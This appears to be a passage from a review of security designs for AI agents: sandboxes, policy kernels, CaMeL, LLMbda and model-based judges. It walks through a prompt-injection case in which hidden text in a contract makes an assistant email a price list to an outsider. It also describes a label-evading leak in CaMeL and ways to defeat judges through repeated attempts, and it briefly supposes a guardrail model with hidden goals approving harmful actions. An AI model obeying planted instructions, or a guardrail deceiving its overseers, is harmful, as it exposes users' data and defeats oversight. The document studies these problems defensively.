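Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, give a plain account of the structure these designs share. An action goes through four steps:

1. The model proposes an action, such as sending an email with a certain recipient and text. At this point the proposal has no effect.
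2. A conventional program checks that the proposal is well formed and compares it with a policy. The same proposal and policy always give the same answer, and unclear cases count as a refusal.
3. If the policy allows the action, the program carries it out.
4. The program logs the proposal, the decision and the result.

The model is then in the position of a user program that makes a system call.

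Popular agents don't work like this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, and three similar ones. All four mix trusted instructions and untrusted data in one model context. They also enforce file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes over that code can probably bypass the permissions. Some of their safety rules are only sentences in the prompt, which later text can override. OpenClaw had more than 100 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue after roughly its first six months.

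### An email that nobody asked for

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant access to its files and permission to send email. An employee asks it to summarise a supplier's contract and send the summary to the finance director. Someone has hidden an instruction in the contract for any AI system that reads it to send the company's price list to an outside address.

Suppose also that the assistant runs in its own partition on seL4, with capabilities to send requests to a file server and a mail server:

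1. The model reads the contract, including the hidden line.
2. It fetches the price list and writes a second email, addressed to the outsider.
3. The assistant uses its capability to pass this email to the mail server. The capability is valid, so the kernel delivers the request.
4. The mail server sends the email.

This doesn't contradict any seL4 theorem. The assistant is a confused deputy that misused authority it needs for its job. Isolation would help if the hidden line instead persuaded the assistant to write and run malicious code, because that code could not read another partition's memory or the passwords stored there.

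### Nitro Sandboxes

Amazon began selling this kind of isolation for agents on 9 November 2026, according to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026). Cloud customers usually run many programs in containers that share one Linux kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose them all. A Nitro Sandbox gives each program a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* that this virtual machine runs directly on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor, beside the customer's main machine rather than inside it.

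In "isolated" mode, the sandbox protects the main machine and its neighbours from the program inside. "Confidential" mode also protects the program from the main machine's administrators. Amazon's key service can then withhold the program's decryption keys until it receives cryptographic evidence of which code is running.

Amazon claims near-native speed for computing and memory, but InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists three trade-offs from the documentation:

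- A sandbox has no direct access to graphics processors.
- A machine can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, or 80 on a machine with 16.
- On machines whose cores each run two threads at once, customers get half the computing power.

The last of these probably involves timing channels. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that different customers' machines never share a core's threads or its first- and second-level caches. If Amazon applies the same rule to sandboxes, one of the core's two threads has to stay idle.

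If the sandbox has no graphics processor, a large model will normally run elsewhere while the sandbox holds the agent's tools and the code it generates, so the sandbox needs a connection to the outside. Cross points out that the hardware boundary doesn't stop an agent from making unauthorised network calls, so customers have to restrict those with separate rules. Even under strict rules, the price list could still be sent out if the rules allowed connections to the mail server.

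Amazon has proved part of the isolation between virtual machines on some machines. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the proofs more exactly than the company's general claim does. They establish confidentiality, integrity, functional correctness and memory safety for the hypervisor calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. They assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

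However, the engine is available only on machines with Graviton5 processors, whereas sandboxes run on most types of Nitro machine. Many sandboxes therefore depend on a hypervisor without these proofs. Saidi doesn't discuss sandboxes, so it is unclear whether the proofs cover every call that sandboxes use, even on Graviton5.

### Three kernels for agents

A hypervisor handles memory and devices, so it cannot tell one email from another. To block the second email, a program has to check actions at the level where the agent proposes them. Three papers from 2026 propose kernels that do this.

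*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a Rust program for agents on personal computers. PunkGo checks each action against a list of what the agent may change, counts it against a budget, holds risky actions for human approval and records everything in a log that reveals tampering. The median delay was under 1.3 milliseconds, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second. This is fast enough for most agents because the model usually takes much longer to choose an action.

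Zhang calls PunkGo a "verified kernel", but the paper only sketches proofs of five properties by hand and leaves machine-checked verification to future work. It lists the correctness of the kernel's code as an assumption, and compares this to seL4's position before its proof. The rule for charging agents to run programs also looks fragile. The charge depends partly on how much output the program produced, and the kernel takes that figure from whoever submitted the action, so an agent could lower its charge by underreporting the output.

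PunkGo also doesn't defend against anyone with root access to the computer. This limitation matters more now that OpenAI's agents can write root exploits for Linux, because an agent might gain root access itself.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the Chinese company Tencent, proposes a more radical design. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest of the files, network addresses and tools its task requires. The system then generates an interface with only the functions needed to use them. If the manifest lists no network addresses, the agent has no network function to call. A gateway outside the agent's partition holds all passwords and keys.

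The bottom layer is a "Ghost Kernel", inspired by seL4, that only allocates memory, divides processor time and measures what is running. But the paper describes an architecture, and it assumes that the kernel is small enough for people to verify or audit intensively. *AgenticOS* lists sending email among the actions that should need human confirmation. In the contract example, the employee would see a message addressed to a stranger, with a price list attached, and could refuse to send it.

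*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts its security layer on top of an ordinary operating system. It labels incoming content by origin and keeps the labels when the agent stores something in memory, so poisoned text can't later be treated as a trusted fact. A simple check on tool calls misses what a tool does after it starts. For example, a policy may allow a tool that runs software tests, and the tool may then start another process that does something else. AgentKernel tries to catch this by using eBPF programs inside the operating system's kernel to compare what the tool does with what the policy allowed.

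This puts an entire conventional kernel in the trusted base, including, on Linux, the eBPF verifier in which Anthropic's researchers found a bug.

Some policies in Sharma and Shah's design depend on a machine-learning classifier, for instance to decide whether a document is confidential. They leave classifiers outside the trusted base because the enforcement program treats a given label the same way every time. But if a classifier labels the price list "public" and the program releases it, the classifier's failure has broken the system's security. By the usual definition, that makes the classifier part of the trusted base.

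### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", came from Google DeepMind in 2025. Debenedetti and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The model that plans the agent's actions never reads the document. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains the parts, and for the employee's request they would work as follows:

1. A "privileged" model receives only the employee's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the contract, gets a summary of it, and emails the summary to the finance director.
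2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs this program line by line.
3. For the summary, the interpreter passes the contract to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

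CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they describe data, whereas a seL4 capability gives a program authority over an object.

The hidden line can affect only the quarantined model's answer. The plan has no step that reads or sends the price list, and the quarantined model can't add one.

The labels matter when the plan takes an important value from a document. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to send the summary to the supplier contact named in the contract. The quarantined model would extract the address, and an attacker who had edited the contract could choose that address without changing the plan. A policy can block the message because the address came from an untrusted source. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of an attack that CaMeL blocks.

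### Benchmark results and the burden of policies

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents everyday tasks, in areas such as email and banking, and plants malicious instructions in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as much more secure than several simpler defences, with a modest drop in completed tasks.

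The loss of utility depends heavily on the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's utility. This is plausible, because office work often requires acting on documents. For example, to pay an invoice, an agent has to take the account number from the invoice, which a strict policy is designed to prevent.

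Someone also has to write a policy for every sensitive tool. According to *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so a rule that allows payments under $100 would also allow fifty payments of $99. *CaMeLoT* adds rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs.

Planning in advance is harder when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the method to agents that operate a desktop computer, and compares their plans with CaMeL's on AgentDojo:

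| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |
| Branches that depend on a model's answer | 2 | 24 |

At each of those 24 branches, a model may have to interpret on-screen content that an attacker controls. The attacker still can't add an action to the plan, but may be able to choose which of the planned actions the agent takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, and untrusted data can steer their plans in the same way.

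### Two leaks and a proved alternative

CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every leak, and Garby and colleagues found two that they miss. Suppose the employee's bank balance is secret. CaMeL blocks a plan that emails an outsider if the balance is above some threshold, because the decision to send depends on the secret. But the following plan, slightly reconstructed from their example, gets through:

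1. Set "rich" and "tmp" to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set "tmp" to false.
3. If "tmp" is true, set "rich" to false.
4. If "rich" is true, email the outsider.

If the balance is high, step 2 changes "tmp" and CaMeL labels it secret. The assignment in step 3 doesn't run, so "rich" stays true and never gets the label. Step 4 then sends the email. If the balance is low, step 3 sets "rich" to false and no email goes out. The outsider can therefore tell whether the balance is high by whether an email arrives. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

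The other leak is at the edge of the system, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the faults in verified distributed systems. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and CaMeL doesn't track information in that loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal another bit.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every operation passes labels on. They used Lean to prove a form of noninterference for it. Because a model's answers are partly random, the theorem compares probabilities instead of single runs. It covers every program in the language, including code the model writes while the agent is running. The proofs cover the interpreter that calls the model, not just a simplified design on paper.

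The theorem still allows a program to leak information through whether it finishes. Programmers can also "endorse" untrusted data, which means declaring it trustworthy. The researchers proved that endorsement doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, but they didn't prove that the endorsed data is trustworthy. On the banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many as CaMeL without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

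### Applying the three conditions

Anderson's panel required a reference monitor to be always invoked, tamperproof and small enough to analyse completely. None of these designs clearly meets all three conditions for a whole agent.

| Design | Always invoked? | Tamperproof? | Small enough to analyse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PunkGo | Only for actions submitted to it | Not against root access | Probably, but unproved |
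| AgenticOS | Intended: the agent has no other interface | Assumed | The kernel, but not the whole gateway |
| AgentKernel | Intended, down to system calls | Only if the operating system is secure | No, it includes the operating system |
| CaMeL | Yes for tool calls in a plan | Only if the system beneath it is secure | Interpreter probably, policies vary |
| LLMbda | Yes for programs in its language | Only if the system beneath it is secure | Yes, with proofs |
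| Nitro Sandboxes | Yes for memory, no for the content of messages | Depends on the hypervisor | Partly proved on Graviton5 |

The small size of the Ghost Kernel can be misleading, because the AgenticOS gateway is also part of the trusted base. The gateway must handle web traffic, encrypted connections and remote logins while holding every password. An attacker who took it over could send any email without compromising the kernel.

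The table also suggests that the two kinds of design depend on each other. A policy program is always invoked only if the agent's code has no other way to reach the network, which a sandbox can ensure. The sandbox needs something to check the messages it lets out. A designer could put the agent's tools and generated code in one seL4 partition, the policy program in a second and the mail server in a third, with no channel from the first to the third. On a suitable verified configuration, seL4's integrity theorem would then show that the agent can't write to the mail server directly. The policy program would need its own proof, like the crypto component on the HACMS quadcopter.

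### What the policy program can't judge

Even that arrangement would leave some versions of the email attack open. Suppose the sandbox permits connections to the mail server, and CaMeL's policies refuse any recipient whose address comes from an untrusted document:

| What the hidden text tries to cause | Sandbox alone | CaMeL with strict policies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code attacks the host machine | Blocked | Blocked: the plan has no such step |
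| The price list goes to an outsider | Sent | Blocked: the plan has no such step |
| The summary goes to a false address in the contract | Sent | Blocked, but so is a genuine address |
| A false summary goes to the finance director | Sent | Sent |

In the third case, the employee asked the assistant to use whatever address the contract gave. The label shows that the address came from the contract, but not whether an attacker put it there. Unless a person checks, the policy has to either accept both genuine and planted addresses or refuse both.

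In the fourth, the hidden text tells the quarantined model to leave out a penalty clause. The finance director is the right recipient and may read the contract, so the policy allows the email. A policy that blocked any text derived from an untrusted document would block all summaries. Similarly, *AgenticOS* acknowledges that sandboxes can't stop an agent from combining permitted actions into a harmful result.

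The interpreter could use its labels to warn that the summary is based on an outside document. But somebody still has to read the contract to find the missing clause, and a company that uses an assistant to avoid that work will be tempted to give the job to another model.

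## Can an AI model itself serve as the trusted base?

If a company uses a second model to check the assistant's summary against the contract, that model becomes part of the trusted base. Three proposals from 2024 and 2025 would put something more capable than a kernel in the trusted base. People would have to trust a mathematical model of the world in one, an AI's estimates of harm in another, and an AI's discretion with secrets in the third.

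### A verifier between the AI and the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs in which an AI can't affect the world until a verifier has approved its output. Besides the AI, each design has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of an output.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
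- The verifier produces a proof that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI proposes a sequence, the world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification sets a limit on the risk that someone could use the sequence to cause harm. The machine makes the DNA only if the verifier establishes that the risk is below the limit.

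The AI can be as opaque as any program running on seL4, because people rely on the other three parts. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. A level 1 world model is a trained black-box simulator, and a level 3 model is one that human experts have fully audited. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is near the bottom, a proof short enough for people to read is at the top, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees.

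Some levels on these scales allow a learned model back into the trusted base. A level 4 specification is written in logic, but it leaves the meaning of some human concepts to a neural network that nobody has interpreted. If "harm" is one of those concepts and the network classifies a toxin as harmless, the machine can be dangerous even though the proof has no errors.

Errors in the world model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited time and watching for signs that the world model is wrong. A self-driving car can't just switch off its controller when such a sign appears, so it would also need a trustworthy backup.

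### A guardrail that estimates harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" trained to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, but not to pursue goals. It could act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause various harms. The system would block the action if an estimate exceeded a limit set by people.

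The estimate must account for rival theories. Suppose the limit on the chance of harm is 0.1% and two theories fit the data. Theory A has 90% of the weight and implies a 0.01% chance of harm, while theory B has 10% of the weight and implies a 5% chance. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%, so the guardrail blocks the action. It would have allowed the action if it had used only theory A, the likelier one.

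If training had left theory B with 1% of the weight instead of 10%, the estimate would fall to about 0.06%, and the action would go ahead. No checker could catch this mistake, because the guardrail produces a number and not a proof. Users have to trust that training came close to the right weights. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training objective has a single best solution, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. This is a good reason to expect improvement, but users can't learn from it how far a particular system is from the solution.

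Users also have to trust that the guardrail has no hidden goals, since an agent in that role could deliberately approve harmful actions. As one precaution, users could ask it about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist, so that it has no reason to choose answers for their effect on events. The paper sets out a research plan, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to pursue it.

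### A model that keeps secrets

Cryptographers have long known how two millionaires can find out who is richer without revealing their fortunes, but cryptographic methods are impractical for messier questions, such as whether two research groups are working on the same idea. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides give their data to a model they trust. They agree in advance on the model, the prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. For the millionaires, the inputs are 32-bit whole numbers and the output is either "first" or "second".

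The proposal has three conditions. The model must keep no memory of the data, the environment must control all information that enters or leaves, and the model must be capable and trustworthy. The first two are familiar isolation problems. Controlling the output also limits the damage from a dishonest model, because a choice between two words reveals at most one bit per run. But if two millionaires use the model to learn who is richer, one who can enter a different number each time can discover the other's fortune in 32 runs by halving the range with each answer. Something outside the model must therefore count the runs, because the model has no memory of them.

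The third condition requires judgement, and Shumailov and colleagues tested it on another classic puzzle, graph 3-colouring. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a valid 3-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no two joined points have the same colour. The researchers generated 1,000 random graphs and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether proposed colourings were valid.

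The model was right only 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. Given its precision of 83%, these figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were valid, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right more often. They also imply that the model approved roughly 8% of the invalid colourings, which is the more serious error for a guard. The prompt may have caused some of the errors, because its instructions numbered the colours 1 to 3 but its example used 0 to 2, and a literal reader would have rejected valid colourings.

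Models have improved greatly since then, so the 35% is out of date. The researchers also observed that the model wrote correct code for checking a colouring more often than it checked one correctly itself, and that observation has held up better.

### The first working version

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) present what they call the first implementation of such a system. They ran three open models inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that encrypts a program's memory and signs a statement of which code is running. Each model had 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

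In one experiment, a party supplied a document containing sensitive names, places and dates, and other parties asked questions about it. As a first defence, Duddu and He trained the answering model to resist attempts to extract the sensitive items. As a second, another model, the monitor, read each answer and had it rewritten if it seemed to leak any of them. The table gives the share of answers that repeated a sensitive item word for word, with the range across the three models.

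| Type of question | No defence | Training only | Training and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–2% | 5–9% | 0–1% |
| Designed by an attack program | 57–100% | 11–18% | 1% |
| Asking for hints or spellings | 22–63% | 14–33% | 1–5% |

The improvement is large, but the last column is a lower bound. Duddu and He counted only the sensitive items that an automatic tool had identified, so any item the tool missed could leak unrecorded. They also measured paraphrased leaks, which required a model as judge. They used Qwen3-8B, which was also the monitor, so the judge would tend to overlook the same leaks as the monitor. The figures in the table don't have this second problem, because they come from a simple text search.

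The hardware's signed statements prove which model produced an answer and from which inputs, but not that the answer doesn't reveal the secret. The system also had a timing channel, since longer answers take longer to generate. Duddu and He closed it by padding every answer to a fixed length, much as time protection pads each domain switch. They left attacks on the hardware's side channels out of scope.

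### Trusting a judge and trusting a checker

A user can rely on a capable model either by accepting its verdict or by asking it for something that a simple program can check. To check a graph colouring, for example, a program compares the colours at the two ends of each edge. This takes a few lines of code, and the result is right even if the model that proposed the colouring was malicious.

Proofs extend this method to much harder questions. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, but note that a few hundred lines of code can check one. Smith reports that Claude wrote proofs for 123 libraries, and because proofs can be checked this way, nobody has to accept Claude's opinion of those libraries.

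*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a more ambitious use of the method, in which one formal-methods specialist directed a fleet of AI agents. In five weeks they built a whole system, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, with machine verification at every layer. The author concludes that checking makes work produced at this speed usable, but doesn't claim that other researchers would get the same result.

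A checker is useful only if somebody can state the question formally. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, confirms that automatic translations from plain language often get the meaning wrong. Some claims, such as "This summary leaves out nothing important", have no good formal statement, so a human or a model has to judge whether they are true.

Bengio's and Shumailov's proposals both depend on a judge. The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues can depend on a checker alone, but only if people write or audit the world model and the specification. If an AI model produces them and nobody audits them, the system relies on that model's judgement.

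### How a learned model differs from seL4

| | seL4 | A learned model acting as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code | 7 to 9 billion parameters in Duddu and He's small models |
| Written specification | About 4,900 lines in its early form | A prompt and training examples, which leave many cases open |
| Proof of behaviour | Covers every input, in verified configurations | None for judgements about harm or secrecy |
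| After an update | Developers rerun the proofs | Developers repeat their tests |
| Repairing a fault | Change the code and rerun the proofs | Retrain the model or add a filter, then test again |

Size is the least important of these differences. A large program can still have a short specification and a machine-checked proof, as Google DeepMind's work on Signal showed. An AI model that judges harm can't be verified this way because it has no specification to prove anything against.

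The last two rows matter most over the life of a system. When the seL4 developers fixed the cache crash on 32-bit Arm, they added a missing check to code that people could read, and the proof checker could confirm that the rest of the kernel still met its specification. Training a model, by contrast, changes many parameters at once, and its side effects are hard to predict. In Duddu and He's document experiment, training against attacks made all three models leak more often on ordinary questions. For gemma-2-9b, it also raised the leak rate from 22% to 33% on questions asking for hints or spellings. The monitor caught most of these new leaks.

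A trusted execution environment can at least reveal that a model has been changed, because it signs a fingerprint of the parameters, but the fingerprint doesn't show how the model's answers have changed. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, and said the proof supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. By contrast, developers of a verified kernel prove it correct and then change it as little as possible.

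### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks. To see how, suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and a verifier has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.

1. The verifier first works out a range for each neuron separately. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so the sum could apparently reach 2. This is too imprecise to prove the property.
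2. The verifier then splits the problem. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is x, which is at most 1.
3. If x is below 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1. The property holds in both cases, so the proof is complete.

Every neuron of this type can be on or off, so each one can double the number of cases. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical verifiers rule out most of these cases in large groups.

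In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, and each network chose among five possible pieces of advice. For one network, they proved that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is always a strong right turn. For others, they found inputs on which the network violated a property the designers wanted.

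Verifiers have since become much faster, and more than a dozen exist. Their annual competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For such a network, verifiers typically try to prove that no small change to a given picture alters the label. A proof covers only that picture and small changes to it, and doesn't establish that the original label was correct.

Even these proofs can have a model gap, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit the rounding to find inputs that break a property the verifier has proved.

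An 8-billion-parameter language model is about 600,000 times the size of one of the aircraft networks. Faster verifiers may narrow that gap, but the lack of a specification is harder to fix. Katz and colleagues could define "near" as a distance and "strong right" as one of five outputs, but nobody knows how to define a harmful request in terms of the numbers that enter a language model. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a research workshop, therefore concludes that the best models lack adequate safety guarantees.

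Another approach is to study a model's internal activity to find out what it is computing. Anthropic uses tools that do this in some of its monitors. But its researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and they don't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### A hundred thousand attempts

Suppose a judge misses one harmful request in 10,000. That miss rate would be excellent for most purposes, but an attacker who can automate requests may be able to try 100,000 times. If each attempt independently has the same chance p of getting through, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

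| Attempts | Judge misses 1 in 10,000 | Judge misses 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 1% |

Against the first judge, the attacker should expect about ten successes in 100,000 attempts, and has an even chance of at least one success after about 6,900. To keep the risk of any success in 100,000 attempts at 1%, the judge's failure rate would have to be a thousand times lower.

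The independence assumption is rarely exactly true, and the real risk can be lower or higher than it implies. If the judge always makes the same decision about a particular request, 100,000 copies of that request have the same 0.01% chance of success as one. If the attacker learns from each refusal, later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

The miss rate also depends on whether the questions are ordinary or designed as attacks. Two of Duddu and He's undefended models leaked on 1 or 2% of ordinary questions but on every question that the attack program designed. Developers who tested such a judge only with ordinary requests would learn almost nothing about how it performs under attack. Since every copy of a model has the same parameters, an attack that works on one copy is likely to work on the others.

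Operators can limit the number of attempts. If three refusals lock an account, an attacker with one account has about a 0.03% chance of getting past the first judge. An attacker with 10,000 accounts again has 30,000 attempts and a 95% chance. A second judge would help only to the extent that it made different mistakes from the first.

Repeating an attack doesn't make it more likely to break a proved property. If the kernel's proof and its assumptions hold, a program without a capability for a page of memory can't write to that page, no matter how many times it tries.

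### What only a judge can do

The best argument for trusting a model is that many important questions are about meaning, such as whether a summary is fair, and a kernel can't answer them. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a regulator who needs to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely, while the company wants to keep its software secret. A model could inspect the software and answer only "yes" or "no". The realistic alternatives are a human inspector, who might remember or sell what they see, or no inspection.

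Cryptography can protect data while a language model processes it, but doing so is still very slow. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token, which is roughly a short word of text. Their own models answered a question in 2 or 3 seconds, and the monitor added about 9 seconds.

The danger depends on how much authority the judge has. Suppose a sandbox and a policy program already limit what an agent can do, and the judge can only refuse actions that they would have allowed. If the judge fails, the agent can do no more than it could without a judge. An attacker who plants instructions in the contract may fool the judge too, but if the judge has no tools and can answer only "allow" or "refuse", the attacker can gain at most a wrong answer.

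The judge becomes part of the trusted base when people relax the other limits because of it. For example, a company might let its assistant email anyone as long as the judge approves. The assistant can then send out the price list if the judge wrongly approves a single email.

Refusing an agent's action can itself cause harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and is then blocked from booking another, the customer is worse off. The survey also finds that runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, is the only approach with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead.

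### The dispute over provable safety

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, criticises the plan of Dalrymple and colleagues. It argues that the plan goes far beyond the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in buildings and bridges, because its supporters hope for very strong proofs about safety in the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection that the world is too complicated for any model to support such proofs, and they give three replies.

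Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but somebody has to estimate the uncertainty, and the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ shows how quickly the guarantee can shrink over a long plan.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would have to predict the world well. However, people may not be able to audit a model that an AI can use. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the AI's plan to be safe whichever of these they do. That would be sound if the range were wide enough, but a wide range could rule out most useful plans,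 because people can react badly to almost anything.

The third reply is the most convincing. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing them down in a world model lets other people challenge them. seL4 supports this, since auditors can use its published assumptions to decide where to look for faults. But those assumptions concern only a processor and about 1,500 lines of unproved code, and some of them were still false. A world model for medicine or the climate would contain far more assumptions, many of them less certain.

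A researcher who works with Max Tegmark, a co-author of the plan, replied on LessWrong to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He conceded that the transition to provably safe technology could involve "great hardship and loss of life", but argued that stronger adversaries and more mathematically capable AI would soon make formal methods both necessary and practical. He also argued that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. The seL4 developers designed their kernel this way, but no one has found a comparable way to design a language model.

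Dalrymple and colleagues also list more modest goals, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA machines that can't make certain pathogens. These are easier because the specification can be short. A DNA machine can check each order against a fixed list of sequences without judging whether the order is harmful, but it won't stop a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

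*Mathematics for Safe AI*, from ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked on these ideas, counts about 3 papers on formal methods in AI in 2018 and 30 in 2023. Some of the effort has since moved from the models to the computers that run them. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* originally covered guaranteed safe AI, but its late 2025 edition announced a turn towards AI security. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure AI runs on. That infrastructure is largely conventional software, such as kernels, hypervisors and compilers, which people know how to specify.
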